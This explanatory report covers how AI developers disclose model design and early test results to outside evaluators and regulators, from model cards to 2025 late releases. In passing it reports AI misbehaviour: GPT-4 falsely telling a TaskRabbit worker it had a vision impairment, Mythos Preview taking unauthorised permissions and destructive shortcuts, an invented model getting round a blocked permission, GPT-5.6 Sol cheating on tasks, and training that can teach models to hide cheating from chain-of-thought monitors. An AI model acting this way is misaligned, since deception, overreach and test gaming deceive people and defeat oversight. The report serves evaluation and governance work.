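# How AI developers share model design and early test results with outside researchers and regulators

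## What outsiders need to know about a new AI model, and when

A company that trains an advanced AI model knows more than anyone else about how its engineers built the model and how it behaved in the months before its public release. Outside researchers and regulators learn some of this through published documents, confidential reports, test access before release and, since September 2026, outsiders who work inside the company.

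Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, explain why the developer (the company that trains a model and decides how people use it) should share what it knows. Officials need to see how companies build and use their models to decide what rules should target. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. Kolt and colleagues asked for timely and reliable information, and what counts as timely or reliable depends on how the developer builds the model.

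### The life of a model

Developers begin training a large language model with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and other data. To make the model useful, engineers then show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program, or another model, rewards the better attempts. Throughout training, the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint can behave quite differently from an early one. Employees often use the model before anyone else. According to *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a public risk report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, the company first used Claude Mythos Preview widely in-house, then gave a small set of customers access, and did not release it generally.

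Outside evaluators test a model or review the developer's evidence about it, often under an agreement that gives them access before release. Regulators are public authorities with legal powers over developers. Independent researchers have no arrangement with the developer and study released models and published information. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has worked both with and without developer agreements. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a partnership and its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as done with no company involvement.

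A developer has two kinds of information about a new model. Design information covers how the developer made it: the training data, the amount of computing power, the network's architecture, the scoring rules in reinforcement learning, and the safeguards. Early properties are what people at the company observe before release, such as test scores, an ability to find security holes, or an attempt to get around a blocked permission. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing architecture, data and training objectives only with governments, because they are commercially sensitive. Results of safety tests, incidents and signs of dangerous capabilities would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. They concede that the two categories are hard to separate, because a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions counts as both a capability and a safeguard.

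Properties found early can also lead developers to change a model's design. After internal pilot use revealed worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for taking permissions it had not been given and for using destructive shortcuts.

### Why the model alone is not enough

An evaluator with access to a model can give it tasks and record what it does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats this as only part of what an evaluator needs, along with information about the model and time to work, and sorts access arrangements into three levels accordingly. The same output can have several causes, and an evaluator can often tell which one is responsible only by knowing the model's history. Published information seldom provides what evaluators need. According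 to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, it usually lacks the exact conditions of a test, grounds for thinking that the result applies in other settings, and any sign of whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

To interpret a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, an evaluator needs to know whether the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A model that answers 85 of 100 questions correctly may be able to solve problems of that type, or it may be repeating answers it saw during pre-training. The score is the same either way, and rerunning the test won't show which explanation is right. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing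 diagrams with code. The drawing looks less impressive to someone who knows that people have posted collections of TikZ animals online, where a developer could have gathered them as training data. If any benchmark questions were in the training data, the evaluator has to discard them and score the rest. Otherwise, the original score is evidence of a general ability.

Developers differ in how much they disclose about whether a test was in the training data. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a public document about the model and its tests), OpenAI says only that its data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. This doesn't show whether a given test was included. Anthropic was more specific about the tests it used to look for misaligned behaviour in Mythos Preview. It kept the public test sets out of the training data by using canary strings, unique markers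 that test writers put in their files for this purpose, and it built no near-copies of the tests for training.

An evaluator can also avoid the question by keeping the test secret. The American standards agency NIST (2026) now offers to run models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment. But the test must also stay secret from the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is hard when the evaluator must send its test questions through the developer's servers.

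Evaluators need to know whether anything in training rewarded or penalised a model for its reasoning text. Many current models write out intermediate steps, their chain of thought, before they answer, and evaluators read these for signs that a model plans to cheat or has recognised a test. If the scoring program in reinforcement learning can read this text as well as the answer, an attempt may receive a lower reward when its reasoning mentions cheating. Training may then push the model to stop cheating or to cheat without writing about it, and the reasoning text looks equally clean in both cases. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, warns that the usefulness of this text for catching misbehaviour may be fragile under different training procedures.

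A developer can train on a model's reasoning text by accident. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning text in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. An outsider who saw only the model's output could hardly have discovered this. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, wrote in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error significantly reduced its confidence in the model's reasoning text as a guide to bad intent. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how the model reasons, so readers should give less weight to reasoning text that shows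 no bad intent, but they cannot tell how much less. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic disclosed this after that model's release.

A low score can also be misleading, because a capable model can look harmless when elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out its best performance, is weak. Performance depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. METR measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The figure was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold. METR estimated less than an hour with the scaffold from OpenAI's Codex product, though it could not run both on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator with only the Codex scaffold would have reported a much less capable model and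 might have had no reason to doubt the result.

How to interpret the test results depends on whether the developer knows a way to get much better performance from the model. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve results drastically. This assurance was one item on a checklist of points for the developer to confirm in writing, and METR took it on trust.

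Good answers to such questions do not guarantee a clear result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, the raw reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, so it relied on the long-run trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared from its own testing to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

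### Timely information

Information about a new model is timely if it arrives while the decisions it could affect can still change. The most important decisions are whether to start a large training run, whether to use the model inside the company, and whether to release it.

Before a training run, outsiders can learn only about plans, because there is no model to test yet. Kolt and colleagues therefore want governments to hear about upcoming runs, including the architecture, computing power and data. A model's internal use is easier to overlook. METR worries about AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold and systems that can keep themselves running against human attempts to shut them down, either of which could appear before any public release. So when METR forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed that OpenAI might have had a comparable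 model in internal use 60 days earlier.

Sometimes the developer knows too little at this point. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first decided to use the model internally. The most concerning early behaviour surfaced during complex work inside the company, not in its test suite. Requiring Anthropic to share everything it knew at the time would therefore not have helped outsiders.

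*Frontier AI Auditing* credits two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But evaluators have little time to test models before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, evaluators often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

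An invented model, Heron, can put these decisions in order.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the developer could now share | Decisions still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer settles its plan for Heron | Planned computing power, data sources and scoring rules | Training run, internal use, release |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | Departures from the plan | Internal use, release |
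| 3 May | Pre-training ends and later training begins | Overlap between training data and public tests; first scores | Internal use, release |
| 14 June | Engineers find that reward code could read the reasoning text | The error and the share of episodes it affected | Internal use, release |
| 28 June | Staff start using a checkpoint | The tasks and permissions staff give the model | Limits on internal use, release |
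| 12 July | Monitoring catches Heron getting round a blocked permission; engineers add training against this | The incident and the change in training | Limits on internal use, release |
| 23 July | The final checkpoint is ready | Which checkpoint it is; the best known elicitation methods | Limits on internal use, release |
| 9 August | Outside evaluators get access | Answers to the evaluators' questions | Limits on internal use, release |
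| 23 August | Heron goes public with a system card | The public account of design and tests | The next training run; later restrictions on Heron |

If the developer reports the 14 June error that week, evaluators and regulators have two weeks before staff begin using Heron. In that time they could argue for retraining, or for keeping the model away from sensitive work inside the company. If the developer waits until 9 August, staff will have been using the model for six weeks, though evaluators can still discount clean reasoning text in their tests. If the error first appears in the system card, the people who advised on the release did so without knowing about it.

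Delays also reduce the time evaluators have for testing. If they had received the final checkpoint on Monday 26 July, they would have had 20 business days before release. Starting on 9 August, they have ten. If the developer gives them only four, as in SecureBio's case, and they receive an elicitation method on the third day, they will have little chance to repeat any tests.

A test of the checkpoint that staff began using on 28 June does not reflect the training that engineers added in July, so earlier testing is not always better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside review of a test's design is most valuable early, when the developer can still refine the test, while open-ended testing by outsiders works best on a model close to the one the public will use.

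### Reliable information

Reliable information is accurate, complete enough not to mislead, and can be checked to some extent by someone other than the developer. Evaluators currently have limited means of catching false statements. METR said that it had not verified OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had assumed they were true. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance and describes only the lowest as achievable at the start of 2026. At that level, auditors largely take the company's word and cannot detect intentional concealment.

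A developer can mislead outsiders without saying anything false, by running a test ten times and publishing only the best run, or by leaving out a test that went badly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations in a common form, includes a question about whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and calls for a timeline of who received the results at each stage. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outsiders lasting access to the same version of a model keeps developers from reporting only their best runs, because outsiders can then repeat the evaluation.

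A test result can be accurate and complete but come from a different checkpoint than the one released. Bucknall and colleagues see a motive for developers to swap versions deliberately, since the version that does best in a safety test may not sell best. Innocent mismatches are probably more common, because training can change a model a lot between an early test and release. METR, for instance, reviewed failed runs from an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and noted this in its report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would take little effort. The identifier would reveal nothing about the model's design but would let a reader match the test to the product.

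Redacting confidential or hazardous passages does little harm to a report's reliability when readers know where the cuts are. Anthropic marked the cuts in its Mythos Preview report with footnotes that gave the reason. It also promised to give some external reviewers the full text and ask them to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. If cuts are undisclosed, readers can't tell that anything is missing. They also can't be sure a report is complete when a developer can veto an evaluator's text. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

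Developers have several good reasons to withhold information. Architecture and training methods are trade secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" when it left architectural details out of its GPT-4 report. Security is another concern, because a leak of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, would give away a very costly asset. Charnock and colleagues add that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can help someone reconstruct parts of its design. Details of safeguards help people defeat them. Outside tests also take up the time of staff who must set up secure access and answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive only the minimum necessary information. Bucknall and colleagues also list a less creditable motive, which is that secrecy about training data can shield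 a developer from copyright claims. These reasons are strongest for withholding weights, datasets and methods. They are much weaker for refusing to tell an evaluator whether a test was in the training data or whether reward code had access to the reasoning text, since a developer can answer both without revealing how it built the model. Elicitation is harder to resolve, because the technique that would correct a low score may itself be a trade secret.

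## 2018 to 2024: model cards, voluntary pledges and first reports to governments

Researchers first proposed standard documents for machine-learning models because people kept discovering errors only after a model was in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT Media Lab graduate student who found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors with darker-skinned women. The documentation that companies supplied with their models, if any, gave very little idea of how well a model worked or for whom.

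### Documents for a finished model

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted developers to publish a model card, a one- or two-page record, with every model they release. The card has nine sections. The first gives the developer, date, version, model type and some training information. The others cover intended uses, factors that could change performance (groups of people, cameras, lighting), performance measures, test data, training data, results for each group, ethical considerations, and caveats. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles breaks its errors down by age and gender. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

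The card was meant for people choosing or using a model. Mitchell and colleagues expected it to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits of use or release outweighed the foreseeable risks, so anyone who might have argued against the release would read the card too late to influence the decision. Their second sample card covers two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found. Mitchell and colleagues thought developers might find such problems earlier themselves if they had to prepare a card for every launch.

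Mitchell and colleagues made design information largely optional. A developer with proprietary training data could give only basic facts, such as how the data was distributed across groups of people, and did not have to reveal its training techniques. The toxicity card describes the training data as proprietary, though it mentions comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits alongside the cards.

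*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document for the data. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with even the simplest component. The questions in the datasheet fall into seven groups: the reason for creating the dataset, its contents, its collection, its cleaning and labelling, its suitable uses, its distribution, and its maintenance. One question is about errors and redundancies, and another is about confidential material. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

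Work on a datasheet starts earlier than work on a model card. In a version of their datasheets paper dated January 2020, Gebru and colleagues tell creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and then answer each group at the relevant stage, so that they can still change the dataset if a question exposes a problem. This early start benefits the creators, but others get the datasheet only when they get the dataset, and Gebru and colleagues say that it is not proof of what the dataset contains. They also draw a comparison with medicine, where an ethics board and the American drug regulator must review evidence about a drug before a trial on people begins, a role that neither datasheets nor model cards gave to any outsider.

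### GPT-4 and its first outside test

Mitchell and colleagues had allowed companies to keep training details private, and OpenAI did so in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report gave no details of the model's architecture, including its size, or of the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding all of this information, so readers cannot tell which reason applied to which detail. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with more third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

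OpenAI did disclose overlap between the training data and its tests. The training data contained a minority of the exam questions, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score. Parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had entered the training data by mistake, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results. It also said it had deliberately trained on part of the practice material for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. Outsiders could not search the data to confirm any of this. Still, the report is good evidence that a company can tell evaluators about test overlap while keeping the dataset secret.

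OpenAI also knew some things about GPT-4 before it had finished training it. Engineers measure training progress by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss tends to fall predictably as computing power rises, and OpenAI described the relationship with this formula:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The constant $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and found the constants that best fitted their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI entered the model's computing power into the formula to predict its final loss. The finished model's loss closely matched the prediction.

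OpenAI used a similar method to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, and recorded its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI said that other abilities remained hard to predict.

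A developer could give regulators forecasts like these long before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI published its forecasts only with the finished GPT-4, probably more than six months after making them, since it spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch. Its graphs also express computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, which hides the actual amount. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions before future large training runs and hoped others would do the same.

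Before the launch, OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. To test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this system, with a cloud server and a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing another language model on a new server. Another task required getting a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely replied that it had a vision impairment.

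ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for these tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Both limits could make GPT-4 look less dangerous than it was. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a "reliable judgement", yet it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has since written that METR did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

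OpenAI's documentation later became more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) contrasts the large research paper on GPT-3 and the GPT-4 report with the mixture of system cards, launch posts and product pages that OpenAI issued for later models.

### Measuring what developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began scoring developers on their openness in October 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 32 on the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks and tests; and 35 on its distribution and use. The team followed a fixed procedure to search for public information about the flagship models of ten companies. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 85 per cent of the time. All ten companies responded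 to their draft scores, and eight contested some of them.

The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12. Companies disclosed far more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong. They earned 62 per cent of the available points on capabilities, 24 per cent on risks and 26 per cent on safeguards. None offered an outside assessment of whether its safeguards worked. Companies that had released their models' weights earned 53 per cent of the points on resources, while the others earned 9 per cent.

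At least one company satisfied each of 82 indicators, and Bommasani and colleagues concluded that all the companies could easily do better by copying their competitors. This argument is persuasive for facts such as whether an outsider tested a model, but weaker for computing power or data, because a fact that one company can publish without losing anything may be valuable to another company's rivals.

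For the second round, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Of the 19 developers they asked, 14 submitted reports, and the average score rose to 58. Six of the 14 were new to the index and two companies from the first round declined to take part, but these changes do not explain the rise, since the eight developers in both rounds gained 19 points on average. Much of the improvement came from asking developers for reports, which led them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

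AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, the same model the researchers had scored in 2023. It published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the second round, at least several months after release. OpenAI, again scored on GPT-4, gained one point. Across all companies, the score for computing power rose from 17 to 51 per cent, while the score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20 to 7 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this fall to legal risk, because the data may include copyrighted, private or illegal material.

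Their results show that some companies will publish much more if someone asks them precise questions and publishes the score. The information may still have been unreliable, because the scorers judged whether a company had disclosed enough to earn a point but did not independently test whether the disclosure was true. It may also have been late, since a company could earn the point long after releasing its model, as AI21 did.

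### Promises and a duty to report

Governments began asking for information directly in the summer of 2023. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists security testing before release and sharing information about managing risks among them. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that the commitments took effect immediately and that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them.

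The companies also agreed to publish "transparency reports" on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A model card covers mostly the same subjects, and a company can write about all three without explaining how it built the model. Some developers went further and promised the British government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes, according to Kolt and colleagues.

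The United States made part of this a legal duty on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the federal government about their training of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. The duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as genes.

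A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach the larger number, 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can calculate from its plans whether a training run will cross such a threshold, so the government could learn about the run before there was a model to test, and much earlier than it would from a model card. OpenAI had declined to publish the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 seven months earlier. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer that stayed below the threshold had nothing to report, however capable its model turned out to be.

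Kolt and colleagues point out that the order did not specify precisely what the reports had to contain or what form they should take. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter and to include training runs planned for the following six months. This would have given regulators regular notice of developers' plans instead of a single report near release, though a model could still have passed through several checkpoints between reports.

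The bureau never completed the rule. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that his June 2026 order only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release.

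### A proposal for who should receive what

While Biden's order was still in force, Kolt and colleagues proposed a detailed reporting system. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, so the proposal gives weight to developers' worries. It aims to make people aware of risks, give companies a reason to improve their safety practices, and show governments what they need to regulate. It sorts information by who should receive it.

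| What developers would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| Technical reports on their most advanced systems, with extra detail on training and abilities | Governments |
| Current and upcoming training runs, including architecture, computing power, data and reward functions | Governments |
| Present and expected uses of a model, with usage statistics | Governments |
| Safety assessments from before and after release | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
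| Harmful incidents and near misses | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Evidence of dangerous abilities, such as deception or help with weapons | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Alignment techniques, safeguards and monitoring | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Security standards, screening and audits, including cases where these failed | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

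Developers would receive reports from their competitors only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues hope this would attract companies and prevent others from benefiting without taking part. Independent experts would have to keep information secure and would advise governments on what to ask for. Government bodies would also need good security, the technical skill to understand the reports, the legal authority to act on them, and independence. Different agencies could receive different reports, so a biosecurity agency might learn about a model's biological abilities without seeing the rest.

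Under the proposal, incident reports sent to competitors would describe what happened but leave out sensitive details of the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Reports to competitors and experts could also omit the developer's name, although Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might guess it from the tests. Reports to governments would normally include the name. To keep companies from dropping out, the scheme could require them to pay a deposit when they join and return it in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

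A company might also worry that its report will be used against it in court. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing rigorously. They suggest a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in the scheme, and cite precedents in environmental and financial regulation. In a mandatory system, penalties would discourage negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors could help detect it.

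In their biology examples, a list of all biology-related training data, including scientific papers, would go only to governments. But a developer's decision to include or exclude papers on dangerous biology counts as a safeguard, so experts and competitors would learn about it. The examples also put the scaffolding and fine-tuning used in biological tests in the shared category, which would help an expert judge whether weak elicitation explains a low score.

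Outside experts would have more trouble assessing reward functions, because the proposal shares them only with governments. They would learn whether the scoring program could read a model's chain of thought only if the developer reported this among its alignment techniques. Anonymous reports create a similar problem, since an expert who does not know which model was tested cannot compare the result with other evidence about it.

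Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should report a fixed number of days before or after release, or when a model reaches a certain level of ability or risk, which is harder to define. They also ask whether governments should receive the information earlier than competitors and experts.

### Access before and after release in 2024

*Politico* reported in April 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, had still not been able to test most leading developers' new models before release. Google DeepMind was the exception and had allowed some access. In 2023 the companies had promised "early or priority access" without agreeing on a date, a version of the model or a minimum period for testing, so it was hard to show that any of them had broken its promise.

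METR lists an evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude, carried out with their developers, in March 2023. The next evaluation it lists with a developer came 17 months later, in August 2024, and covered GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. These are the dates of METR's reports and don't show when METR had access to the models. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview sooner, on the day of the model's release in September 2024.

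Governments responded to the thin results with more agreements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company assesses severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. The companies could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They promised to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This resembles Kolt and colleagues' division between recipients, but it let the companies decide what was appropriate.

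In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into evaluating and reducing risks. The agreements were firmer than a general pledge because they named the body that would do the testing. They were voluntary, however, and the announcement gave no minimum number of days for access before release.

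Most researchers had no agreement with a company and could test only what it had released. Even this carried risks, because a company's terms of use might forbid the attempts to provoke harmful behaviour that a safety test requires, and either a lawsuit or an account suspension could end a study. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to commit not to take legal action against researchers who tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found, and not to suspend their accounts.

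This safe harbour would protect people who check a company's claims without its permission, whereas Kolt and colleagues' would protect a company that reports on itself. Bommasani and colleagues found in their 2024 round that companies had become more open about what their policies allow and how they enforce them. The average score for policies on model behaviour rose from 23 to 69 per cent. They argue that clearer policies reduce researchers' legal uncertainty. But a company that publishes a clear ban on adversarial testing also scores well for openness, and researchers still need its permission to run the tests.

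## 2025: public reports that came late or left out how tests were done

Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model in 2025 without a public report on its safety tests. Google and xAI published their reports weeks later, and OpenAI decided not to publish a system card. The White House commitments of 2023 called for public reports but set no deadline, so a company could publish late and still claim to have met them.

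### Three releases without a report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, according to Promptfoo (2025), a vendor of tools for testing AI models. Developers could use it through Google AI Studio, and subscribers through Gemini Advanced. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it dropped the second promise from that paragraph. The fuller report came out on 27 June, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

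OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April. It told the technology site TechCrunch that it would not issue a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August.

| Model | Release | Public report | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Model card, 16 April | 22 days | The model was still a preview |
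| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Fuller report, 27 June | 94 days | Full reports follow general availability |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | None planned | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card, 20 August | 42 days | None known |

According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Holding back a long report makes some sense, because a preview may change and the report would soon be out of date. Google could still have issued a short card with its results on 25 March, since it said it had finished testing before the launch, and revised it later, as it did in May. The White House commitments covered significant public releases and made no exception for previews.

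In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of a breach of trust. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check the safety of its models, including Gemini 2.5. These checks may have kept the British government informed, but independent researchers had no model card for the first 22 days after release.

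OpenAI's explanation has more support in the commitments themselves, which applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier. By April 2025, other models, including some of OpenAI's own, were ahead of GPT-4.1. However, the commitments gave GPT-4 as an example of the frontier in 2023, and GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4. If the frontier moves with every release, a company can put out a very capable model without a report as long as a stronger one already exists.

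xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, but it had written a safety framework of its own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, use Grok 4 as their example of a company failing to follow through, because xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results and the model came out without a card.

OpenAI was late with another report that year, publishing the system card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after the tool's release, according to Fortune. Arguments about what counts as a preview or a frontier model are hard to settle under a voluntary pledge, and only a legal deadline would make a late report a clear violation.

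### What the reports contained

When Google's card finally arrived, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Two larger studies suggest that the problem went well beyond Google.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. It was the third round of a Stanford-led index that had scored developers in 2023 and 2024. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

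Part of the fall is probably due to a harder test. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept nine unchanged. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The new rules required it to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

Participation fell too. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports and got seven, half as many as in 2024. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Since companies disclose more when they submit reports, fewer submissions would lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. Companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon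 emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results may lead to lawsuits.

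The index scores only one flagship model for each company, so a developer's score can look better than its overall record. OpenAI got its point for o3, whose system card came out on 16 April 2025, but it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card two days earlier.

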